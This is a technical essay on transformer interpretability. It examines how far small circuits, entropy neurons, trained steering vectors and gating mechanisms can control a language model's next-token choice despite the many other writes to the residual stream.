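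The writes do not need to have equal lengths. If the aligned write has length a and the others have a combined length of S, the factor becomes

a√d / S

This exceeds 1 when the aligned write's norm share is greater than about 1/d, which is 0.024 percent in the example. The threshold does not depend on N, so splitting an MLP layer into thousands of neurons adds competitors but does not weaken the aligned write if the combined length stays the same and the directions are still random.

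Research on memory in artificial networks uses the same arithmetic. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that store a series of items as a sum of vectors with random keys. They define the sensitivity of a readout as its signal divided by the standard deviation of the crosstalk, meaning the interference from all the other stored items. For retrieving one vector from a sum of m random vectors in D dimensions, *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) gives a sensitivity of

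Z = √(D / (2m − 1))

The denominator is nearly twice as large as in the derivation above because the test compares two noisy readouts, one for a vector in the sum and one for a vector outside it. With 899 dimensions, the test separates 20 summed vectors from 1,000 others without any errors 98.4 percent of the time.

The more candidates there are, the larger the correct item's readout has to be, because in Frady and colleagues' formula for accuracy it must exceed every other candidate's. Among 50,000 random readouts, the largest is typically a little more than 4 standard deviations above the average. If a write gives one token a readout 2 standard deviations above the average, that readout would usually exceed any particular other token's, but in a vocabulary of this size some token's would almost always be higher. At 6 standard deviations, it would usually be the largest. A weakly aligned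 circuit therefore depends on other components to narrow the choice first.

### When the other writes lean the same way

The derivation relies on independent random directions. Frady and colleagues obtain these by using random input weights, but nothing guarantees them in a trained transformer. Suppose instead that each of the 1,056 other writes leans slightly against the aligned one, with an average cosine of −0.01. Their contributions now add up in proportion to N, not its square root:

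1,056 × (−0.01) = −10.6

The aligned write contributes +1, but the opposing writes together far outweigh it, and they would still outweigh it if it were three times as long. Yet no single opposing write looks unusual. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in either direction, and each opposing write's cosine is smaller than that, at 0.01 in magnitude.

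The table shows how quickly the balance changes. It keeps the random variation of 0.51 and adds a common lean.

| Average cosine of the others | Their average total | Aligned write of length 1 wins | Aligned write of length 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% | almost always |
| −0.0005 | −0.5 | 82% | almost always |
| −0.001 | −1.1 | 46% | almost always |
| −0.01 | −10.6 | almost never | almost never |

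A mathematical analysis of a related problem shows how much the random and coherent cases differ. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. The network adds up the active features' directions, then estimates which features are active by taking dot products and discarding any result below a threshold. For random sets of active features, the number of active features at which recovery usually works grows roughly in proportion to d, but the limit grows only with √d if recovery has to work for every possible combination. The cosines between well-spread directions are about 1/√d, so √d features whose interference has the same sign can match the signal.

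Ignoring constants and logarithms, these limits are about 4,096 and 64 for the example model. The model has 1,056 other writes, which is between the two limits, so their number alone cannot determine whether the small circuit controls the output. The dispute over dilution is therefore about how coherent the other writes are, meaning how much they point the same way along the readout direction.

Coherence can also help a small circuit. Ten writes of length 1, each with a cosine of only 0.2 to the readout direction, contribute 2 in total, twice as much as one perfectly aligned write of the same length. A circuit may need to combine small contributions in this way, since *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's logit (a nat is a unit of log-probability).

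#### Evidence on coherence in trained models

Measurements of trained models rule out full independence. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used 10,000 passages of text to compare the residual stream after different layers in each of 16 language models. They summarize the similarities in one number, which would equal 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers, if the updates of all L layers were equally varied and uncorrelated. Fifteen of the models scored about 20 to 44 percent below the formula's value, so their successive states were more alike than uncorrelated updates would make them. Gemma 3 12B was no longer an exception once the researchers corrected for unusually long vectors at the first token.

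Correlations between the updates largely explained the gap, while differences in their size did not. This does not show that most writes oppose, or support, a given answer. The similarity measure ignores rotations, so two updates that point in different directions can count as similar if they distinguish the passages in the same way. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged over all positions in a passage, whereas a prediction depends on the stream at one position.

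Liu and colleagues found that successive updates in Pythia point in nearly unrelated directions, but this does not rule out a harmful lean either. The updates could still have an average cosine of 0.01 with a readout direction, which would be enough to reverse the result.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's write and the residual stream it is added to. After a short initial phase, the cosines in the first half of the model were mostly negative, which they interpret as erasing information. Around the middle they turned positive, as if later layers were strengthening what was already there. Layers in the first half might therefore erase an early write along a readout direction. If the write reaches the second half, many later layers might strengthen it, but they might also strengthen the writes that oppose it. A cosine with the whole stream also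 depends mostly on the directions in which the stream is largest, and these may have little to do with the decision.

More direct evidence comes from prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) breaks down the forbidden word's logit by component. The MLP in every late layer raised that logit, with or without the instruction and whether or not the model used the word. Attention in layers 25 to 27 lowered it. Here many components do act in the same direction, and the ones carrying the instruction have to outweigh their total. But this measures only one word's logit, so part of the MLP layers' contribution may have raised the logits of rival words too.

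### Large writes that the readout ignores

A write at right angles to the readout direction has a decision share of zero, but it can still affect the result through normalization, because it makes the stream longer. Let S be the length of the rest of the stream, and add a write of length R at right angles to it and to the readout direction. The total length grows from S to √(S² + R²), so every other component's contribution is smaller by a factor of

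S / √(S² + R²)

The 1,056 random writes of length 1 have a combined length of about 32.5. Adding an orthogonal write of length R = 32.5 multiplies every other readout by 0.71. With R = 100, the factor is 0.31, and the added write accounts for about 90 percent of the squared norm but favors neither word.

Suppose the logit difference was 2 before the addition, which gives the leading word a probability of 88 percent. This falls to 80 percent with R = 32.5 and to 65 percent with R = 100. A model that always picks the most likely word would still choose the same one, but language models often draw the next word at random according to its probability. With R = 100, the less likely word would then appear in 35 percent of cases instead of 12.

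In models that use LayerNorm, the leading word itself can change, because the learned bias adds a constant to the logit difference that does not shrink when the writes' contribution does. If the writes contribute +2 and the bias −1, the leading word is ahead by 1. Multiplying the writes' contribution by 0.31 gives +0.62 − 1 = −0.38, so the other word leads.

#### Entropy neurons

Researchers found real examples in the last MLP layer of GPT-2, where a few neurons had unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, should have shrunk those weights if they did nothing useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed how these neurons work. They are called "entropy neurons", a name from earlier work that refers to the entropy of the model's output, a measure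 of how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly they affect the unembedding's output. The effect drops almost to zero after about the 755th of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to the few remaining directions, which increases the norm of the residual stream while leaving the unnormalized logits nearly unchanged.

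To confirm that normalization carries the effect, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once letting the normalization scale respond and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the total effect. Because these neurons are in the last layer, no later head or MLP layer could have produced the rest of the effect.

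One of these neurons has a large effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. The model became much more confident during the repetition, as expected from its induction heads. When they prevented the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by up to another 70 percent. The neuron normally reduces the model's confidence, which slightly raises the loss when the prediction is correct but avoids a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

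Induction heads help activate this neuron. When the researchers forced one of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell significantly, and it fell further when they also disabled two more heads. A circuit that detects repetition can therefore change the model's confidence through a neuron that promotes no particular token.

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Removing them again changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top prediction. They also describe token frequency neurons, which directly change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons can shift a choice between a common word and a rare one.

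In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed this mechanism from GPT-2 models by replacing the input-dependent division with division by a constant, and trained the models a little further to adapt. Fixing any of the three main entropy neurons at its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified model. The modified model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, although Baroni and colleagues think the neurons' lack of effect may be only part of the reason.

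*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines the link between entropy neurons and induction heads, and suggests that entropy neurons may help regulate copying from the context. When adjusting ordinary confidence, a few neurons can influence every logit by changing the norm of the residual stream, but this gives them little control over which token ranks highest. Even larger values, known as massive activations, occur mainly at the first token, so they matter more for attention than for the final normalization.

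### Ways of measuring influence

The length of a write is easy to measure but a poor guide to its influence. Decision share accounts for the write's direction, but it also has limitations.

#### Direct effects and normalization

Decision share relies on direct logit attribution, and so on a fixed normalization scale. For a write c and a final stream x, the approximate and exact direct effects on the logits are

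approximate = U c / σ(x)

exact = U x / σ(x) − U (x − c) / σ(x − c)

where U is the unembedding matrix and σ the scale that normalization computes for the vector in brackets (leaving out LayerNorm's centering and bias). Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 66 percent. In the version with a constant scale, it was zero.

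An error of this size could change the ranking of similar heads. It may matter less for a choice between two words, because a change of scale can move all the logits together, and any shift they share cancels in the difference between two logits. The fixed-scale method also misses almost all of an entropy neuron's effect.

#### Effects on the whole distribution

Another approach measures how far a contribution changes the output probabilities. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the "effectiveness" of a connection is

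½ × average over inputs of Var_p(a)

where a lists the connection's contributions to the logits, and Var_p is their variance across tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. A contribution that raises every logit equally has no variance and counts for nothing. One that raises a very unlikely token counts for little.

When only two tokens are in play, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance reduces to

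p(1 − p) × Δ²

where Δ is the contribution to the logit difference. The same Δ counts about 25 times as much at even odds as when one token has a probability of 99 percent. The measure therefore gives most weight to close contests, where many components are pivotal, and a high score is not in itself a sign of dominance.

This measure clearly separates a connection's size from its effect. In the one-layer model, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", a continuation that never occurred in the training data. Other paths reliably outweighed this connection, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective connections. Across the model, removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. Most connections therefore mattered little, but the number that helped the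 model's predictions still appeared to exceed the original network's 2.9 million parameters.

#### Variance-based sensitivity

Dominance is about variation over inputs, and a method from statistics, Sobol sensitivity analysis, measures exactly that. We run the network on one input and record the readout Y. Then we replace a single component's write with its write on another input, let the later layers respond, and record the new readout Y′. The sensitivity index is

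T = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 Var(Y))

If the components contribute independently and their contributions add up, the numerator is on average twice the variance of the component's contribution, and T is the component's share of the total variance. The component dominates when T is greater than one half. A constant component has T = 0, even if the network fails without it.

The index also detects components that act through others. Let Y = g × a, where g and a are each +1 or −1 at random, and suppose that g only flips the sign of another component's write. The decision share of g is zero, but replacing g reverses the sign of Y half of the time. The average squared change is 2 and Var(Y) is 1, so T = 1 for g, and the same calculation gives T = 1 for a. Both fully control the outcome, because changing either one reverses it. When components interact, their indices can therefore add up to more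 than 100 percent, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) adapted this method to transformers and compared the effects of swapping a write and setting it to zero. The paper divided GPT-2 Small into 24 groups, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer, and tested the model's recall of facts. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model ranks "Yahoo" first. Replacing the first MLP layer's write at the last position with its write from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival dropped "Yahoo" to 95th place.

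Across 500 pairs of prompts, the swapping measure ranked this MLP layer first, while direct logit attribution, zero ablation and a gradient-based method ranked it between 9th and 13th. Swapping the layer's write caused 2.31 times as much disturbance as removing it, so incorrect information was more harmful than missing information. To trace the effect, Guo and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the late layers' writes at their original values. Holding them fixed removed 82 percent of the disturbance, so most of the MLP layer's influence passed through later layers.

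The ranking by swaps also identified components that could preserve much of the model's performance on their own. When the researchers kept only the top two groups in that ranking and set the other 22 to zero, the model retained 70 percent accuracy and 78.5 percent of its original logit difference. With only the top two groups ranked by zero ablation, it retained 57.4 percent accuracy and 26.4 percent of the difference.

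The roles depended on the task. On prompts that asked the model to identify who received an object, removing the first MLP layer's write did more harm than swapping it. Even on factual recall, the layer did not dominate in the sense defined above, because its index was about 0.18, well short of one half. The index over all inputs could be higher, because Guo and colleagues chose replacement writes from prompts on which the model had a similar margin between the correct and incorrect answers.

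## Trained vectors that change behaviour by pushing on the output directions

In principle, one write can decide between two words if it points along their readout direction. Researchers can test this in a real model by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream and seeing what changes. Early steering vectors came from the difference between a model's internal states on contrasting prompts, such as positive and negative reviews. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning to find the vector. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the vector, but not the model's weights, to make the correct attempts more likely.

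In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trained vector at the end of every layer in four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained and tested the vectors on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the vectors contain only about 131,000 numbers, but they raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66 to 87 percent, the same as training all the weights. Over sixteen combinations of model, training set and test set, accuracy with the vectors ranged from 7 points below full training to 8 points above it.

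They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies skills a model already has. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features. Some of the gains may also come from better formatting. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so a model that scored 0.6 percent before training may have solved many more problems than that.

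The method also works on image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors trained in a frozen generator improved it more than ordinary reinforcement learning had improved two other versions of the same model.

### One vector at one layer

With a vector at every layer, it is hard to tell which vectors matter. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, therefore trained a vector at one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers). The vector starts at zero. For each training problem, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward of the 16. If 4 are correct, each correct answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

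The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. The models drew each token at random according to its probability.

| What training could change | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| One vector, second-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
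| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The last-layer vector closes 51 percent of the gap between no training and full training in Qwen, but only 20 percent in Llama. In Qwen, the vector has 3,584 entries, while the model has 7.6 billion parameters.

Random sampling accounts for part of these gaps. When the untrained models always choose the most likely token, Qwen scores 24.8 percent and Llama 21.5 percent. Under the same rule, the last-layer vector raises Qwen's score to 38.7 percent but Llama's only to 21.6 percent. The last-layer vector therefore seems to do little more in Llama than offset some of the harm from random sampling.

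### Raising the odds of "To"

No layer follows the last one, so its vector s can act only through the final normalization and the unembedding. If σ stays fixed, s adds an amount b_v to the logit of each token v, and the probabilities change accordingly:

b_v = u_v · s / σ

new p_v = p_v exp(b_v) / (sum over all tokens w of p_w exp(b_w))

The vector acts at every position, but it changes the likely outcome only where "To" was already reasonably likely. Raising the logit of "To" by 3 relative to every other token multiplies its odds by about 20. This would raise a probability of 10 percent to 69 percent, but a probability of 0.001 percent to only 0.02 percent.

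This is close to what Sinii and colleagues found in Qwen. The trained vector aligned best with the unembedding vector of the token "To", with a cosine of 0.37, about 22 times the typical size for two random directions in 3,584 dimensions. Over 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were for "To" as the first token of the answer. Without the vector, starting each answer with "To" raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

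This vector does not dominate the choice under the earlier definition, because its direct contribution hardly varies from input to input. It is pivotal where the margin is small, as it often is at the first word of an answer.

The result for Llama is less clear. The tokens best aligned with the vector were variants of "final" and "Step", with cosines of at most 0.12, and the vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first token. Starting the answer with "Step" also helped the untrained model. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps acting after the first token and disturbs later steps.

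### The route through the last MLP layer

The second-last layer's vector, which is followed by only one block of attention and MLP, raises accuracy more than the last layer's vector. To find out which part of the block matters, Sinii and colleagues added the same vector at different points. When they added it after the whole block, so that the block could not respond to it, Qwen's accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, more than half of the gain remained.

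One attention head in Qwen accounted for the rest. Adding the vector only to what this head copies, and leaving its queries and keys alone, was enough to restore the full effect. Because attention weights sum to one, the result does not depend on where the head attends (ignoring the normalization before it):

sum over j of a_j W_O W_V (x_j + s) = sum over j of a_j W_O W_V x_j + W_O W_V s

The head therefore turns one fixed vector into another and adds it to the stream just before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point reached 38.8 percent, slightly more than the original 36.9. In Llama, about 70 percent of the gain remained without attention, and no single head explained the rest.

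The second-last layer's vector also promoted "To", but its other effects depended on the context. For example, it favored "calculations" over "solution", and comment markers and line breaks over continuing the current sentence. These effects may make the model less likely to end its reasoning too early.

Vectors in the middle of the network worked even better. By the last layer, the other layers' vectors had shifted the stream in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between the shifts in Qwen. The cosine between these shifts and the last-layer vector's shift was only about 0.21. The most effective vectors therefore did not work mainly by pushing toward "To". Direct alignment with the readout produced about half of the possible gain in one model and a fifth in the other, and the rest depended on how later layers responded.

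### How one early token changes the rest of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This lets a small change grow without any further push:

1. At the first position, the vector raises the probability of "To", and the model draws it.
2. The embedding of "To" enters the residual stream at its own position, where attention heads at every later position can read it.
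3. The frozen weights predict a second token that fits after "To". That token joins the input as well, and so on to the end of the answer.

Let q be the probability that the answer starts with "To", a the accuracy when it does, and b the accuracy when it does not. Then

accuracy = q a + (1 − q) b

Suppose that a is 40 percent and b is 10 percent. Raising q from 20 to 90 percent then increases the accuracy from 16 to 37 percent. The vector does none of the mathematics, which the rest of the network carries out in both cases. A component may thus need to determine only one token in an answer of 1,000.

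#### Swapping a few tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measures how often ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates all the weights, noticeably changes a model's next-token probabilities. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, one with a mild recipe called SimpleRL and the other with a stronger one called DAPO. The SimpleRL version gave almost the same probabilities as the original at more than 98 percent of token positions, and the DAPO version did so at 83 percent.

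The team then let the original model write answers to AIME 2024 problems, but drew the next token from the trained version wherever the two differed strongly. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4 percent, raised accuracy from 8 to 25 percent, matching the trained version. Conversely, inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained version's answers lowered its accuracy to 8 percent. DAPO produced a larger improvement, and reproducing it took about 280 tokens.

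Where the two models differed strongly, the SimpleRL version's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 90 percent of the time. The replacements often looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, yet they led to different answers. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token determined the result. On average, the two models differed most at the start of an answer.

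These experiments strongly support amplification, but they do not show that a small circuit could use it. The researchers ran both 32-billion-parameter models at every step to decide where to intervene and with which token. A circuit that steered by changing a few tokens would have to detect the right moments itself.

#### Uncertain tokens

The model's uncertainty is one clue to such a moment. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million predictions by Qwen3-8B on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20 percent were above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. The most uncertain tokens included "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often introduce a new step.

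When Wang and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to that 20 percent of tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when it was trained on all tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model did better than when it was trained on all tokens, by 8 points on AIME 2024 and 11 on AIME 2025. Training only on the other 80 percent severely reduced performance.

An uncertain (high-entropy) token is easy to change, but the change may not matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that less than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens had a planning function, while many of the others only varied the phrasing. A circuit that pushed at every uncertain token would often just replace one word with a synonym.

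### Training thirteen numbers

If the rest of the network does most of the work, very little information may be enough to redirect it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme. They changed each weight matrix W in the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct according to

W_new = W + U Σ (v1 P1 + v2 P2 + ... ) V^T

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Only the numbers in v are trained, and many weight matrices can share them. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 percent.

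Part of that gain may come from the test setup. In a second set of experiments, the same model scored 88 percent on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised that to 92 percent. The harder benchmarks in that set are more informative. Across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 40 percent to 50 percent with 13 trained numbers and to 55 percent with full training. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

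The experiment shows that thirteen numbers can be enough to change how a capable model behaves. They are not equivalent to a thirteen-part circuit, however, because they alter weight matrices in almost every part of the model, and thousands of components may behave differently as a result.

### What a natural circuit would have to do

A steering vector is added from outside the network. Sinii and colleagues trained theirs without weight decay, so nothing penalized long vectors. A circuit would have to arise in ordinary training, where weight decay applies and the same weights may serve other purposes. It would also have to use the input to compute what it adds to the residual stream, while a steering vector is the same for every input.

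Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, show why the difference matters. They trained vectors to imitate models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. One fixed vector at each of the chosen layers recovered more than 85 percent of the improvement on most tasks. At a single layer near the output, however, a fixed vector did much worse than at lower layers. The researchers then let the strength of the push depend on the residual stream h:

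added vector = B g(A h)

Here A reads the stream, g turns the result into a strength between 0 and 1, and B is a fixed direction. The gate improved the results at all four late layers tested, while a version with the same number of parameters but constant strength did not. In late layers the learned strengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the gate worked almost like a switch. Late in the network, when to push seems to matter as well as which direction to push.

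Fixed vectors also failed to reproduce much of what models had learned through training other than reinforcement learning. Performance dropped substantially, and in some settings it collapsed. The success of steering vectors on mathematics may therefore not extend to behavior that requires different corrections on different inputs.

#### Limits on reliability

Even on tasks where steering helps, its effect can depend on details that have little to do with the task.

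- **Strength.** *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steered a model that controls robots. On one benchmark, half strength raised the success rate by 5.4 points and double strength lowered it by 9.6. On another, half strength slightly hurt and double strength was best.
- **Layer.** In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at the 24th and 25th layers reached only about 21 percent, while those at the neighboring layers reached 36 and 38 percent. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalization at the start of the 26th layer.
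- **Prompt.** Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B raised the Instruct version from 3 to 17 percent with one template around the question. With another template, the Instruct version scored about 12 percent with or without them.
- **Model.** Most vectors still helped when the researchers moved them to a closely related model. However, those from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the Instruct version's score by about a point.

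Unlike a vector trained elsewhere, a circuit inside the network could adapt to some of these conditions during training. But it would have the same problem under conditions unlike those in training.

### Directions that the network may not normally use

Pushing a network's internal state along a direction can change its behaviour even if that direction plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection to a related method, subspace patching. In subspace patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy the part of an internal state that lies along one direction from one run into the other. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction carries the information they were looking for.

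Makelov and colleagues give a network with three hidden units as a counterexample. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

The first unit varies but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is called dormant because it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we replace the hidden units' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run with an input of 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as if the third unit had changed to 5, but that unit is still 1. The output changed because copying the variation in the first unit along this direction also activated the second.

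Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and then said that one of them, say John, gave something away. The model had to name the other person as the recipient. Copying one MLP layer's whole activation from a sentence with the names in the other order slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Copying only a learned direction within that layer reduced the preference by 47 percent. The reduction shrank to 13.5 percent when they removed the part of the direction that could not reach the output. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, and they argue that the stream is less prone to the problem.

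In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit example is ambiguous, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, because the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal if we describe the same hidden layer with rotated axes.

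Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, shift the question to the training objective. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole:

effect of whole = effect of part + effect of rest

In a small Qwen model judging movie reviews, a learned direction in the final residual stream changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire input. By the formula, the rest of the state must contribute about twice the total effect in the opposite direction, although the approximation is rough for a change this large. The direction was trained with an objective that kept rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. An unusually large effect in the residual stream can therefore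 also come from the training objective.

Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning are, like patches, selected for their results, whether or not the network normally uses their directions. Cai and colleagues found only 1 to 2 percent of their vectors' squared length in the tenth of directions along which the stream varies most, compared with the 10 percent expected for a random vector. This fits the idea that the vectors exploit little-used directions, but does not prove it. A direction with little variation can still carry important information, and successful reinforcement learning of the full model also shifted the stream mostly outside the high-variation directions.

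A dormant direction is still a problem for the dilution argument, because if a single fixed vector can redirect a model along it, the size of the sum does not protect the output. But the experimenters add the vector themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary training would produce a component that writes along that direction.

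## Control through attention, gates and routing

A component can also change the answer by acting as a gate, which changes how strongly other components act. Suppose that k components contribute a1 to ak to the readout, and that a gate multiplies all of them by a number g between 0 and 1:

readout = rest + g × (a1 + a2 + ... + ak)

If the a's add up to 4, raising the gate g from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 3.2 to the readout. The signal that sets g may be short and at right angles to the readout direction, so its decision share is zero. Its influence depends on the components it gates and appears in the second-order terms of the Residual Expansion Theorem.

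The formula also implies that a gate can only scale the outputs of other components, so changing g has no effect if the gated contributions cancel one another. To favor "are" over "is", the gate has to let through the outputs of a group of components that together favor "are".

Transformers contain this kind of multiplication in attention, in most modern MLP layers, and in the routers of mixture-of-experts models.

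### Attention sinks as switches

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head must attend somewhere even when no position holds relevant information. In many heads, most of the attention then goes to the first token. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. A head copies nearly the same content from the sink for every prompt, so attending to it nearly switches the head off.

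Suppose a head can attend either to the sink, with a score of 3, or to one useful position, with a score of 0. Softmax gives the useful position a weight of

e^0 / (e^0 + e^3) = 1 / (1 + 20.1) = 0.047

or about 5 percent. If something lowers the sink's score by 3.65, to −0.65, the weight becomes

1 / (1 + e^−0.65) = 1 / (1 + 0.52) = 0.66

If full attention to the useful position would add 6 to the logit difference and the sink adds nothing, the head's contribution rises from 0.3 to 3.9.

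Real heads attend over many positions, which can spoil the effect. If the example also had 50 irrelevant positions, each with a score of −1, lowering the sink's score would raise the useful position's weight only from 2.5 to 5 percent, because most of the freed attention would go to the irrelevant positions. The switch works well only if one position other than the sink already scores well above the rest.

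Since the sink's key hardly varies between prompts, its score is close to a fixed linear function of the normalized stream at the current position (leaving out position encodings):

score of sink = m · normalized x

Each head has a fixed vector m. A component that writes against m lowers the sink's score and opens the head. If 20 heads had similar vectors m, one write could open all of them. If each head added 0.5 to the readout at full attention, their total contribution would rise from 0.5 to 6.6.

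*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attention sinks serve as gates by comparing 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, some with explicit gates on attention. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss (lower is better), and the sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Explicit gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
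|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| One per channel, set by the current state | 10.0 | 4.5% |
| One per head, set by the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| One for all heads, set by the current state | 10.2 | 31.2% |
| One per head, same setting for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% |

Attention sinks almost vanished when each head had a gate that could respond to the current state, so sinks probably substitute for such a gate. A single gate shared by all heads was a much worse replacement for sinks. Heads therefore seem to need separate gates, which is evidence against one direction routinely controlling them all.

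Induction heads shift their attention when a sequence repeats. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that three of GPT-2's induction heads place 79 to 97 percent of their attention on the start token in ordinary text. When a random sequence was followed by an exact copy, induction heads put 84 to 93 percent of their attention during the copy on the positions from which they could copy the next token. Some in-context learning also appears to rely on a gate that detects repetition.

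The importance of such a switch depends on what the head writes when the switch is open. Li tried to predict which heads were essential to the models from summaries of the attention patterns and weights, but no summary succeeded in any of the three models tested.

### Gated MLP layers

In the MLP layers of most current language models, each neuron multiplies two readings of the normalized stream h:

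activation = SiLU(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. Suppose the second reading, w_up · h, is 5. If the gate reading is −4, SiLU returns −0.07 and the activation is −0.4. If the gate reading rises to 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and the activation is 8.8. This change in the gate reading alone makes the neuron's write about 25 times as large and reverses its sign.

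A gated neuron's activation has no upper bound, whereas an attention weight cannot exceed one. When w_gate and w_up point in nearly the same direction and the residual stream has a large component along it, the activation grows with the square of that component, so doubling the component quadruples the neuron's output. Adding a vector along one direction of the stream can also raise the gate inputs of many neurons at once, although their output vectors may then cancel.

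### Choosing between experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router uses the stream to compute a score for each expert, and a hard threshold selects the few experts with the highest scores to process the token.

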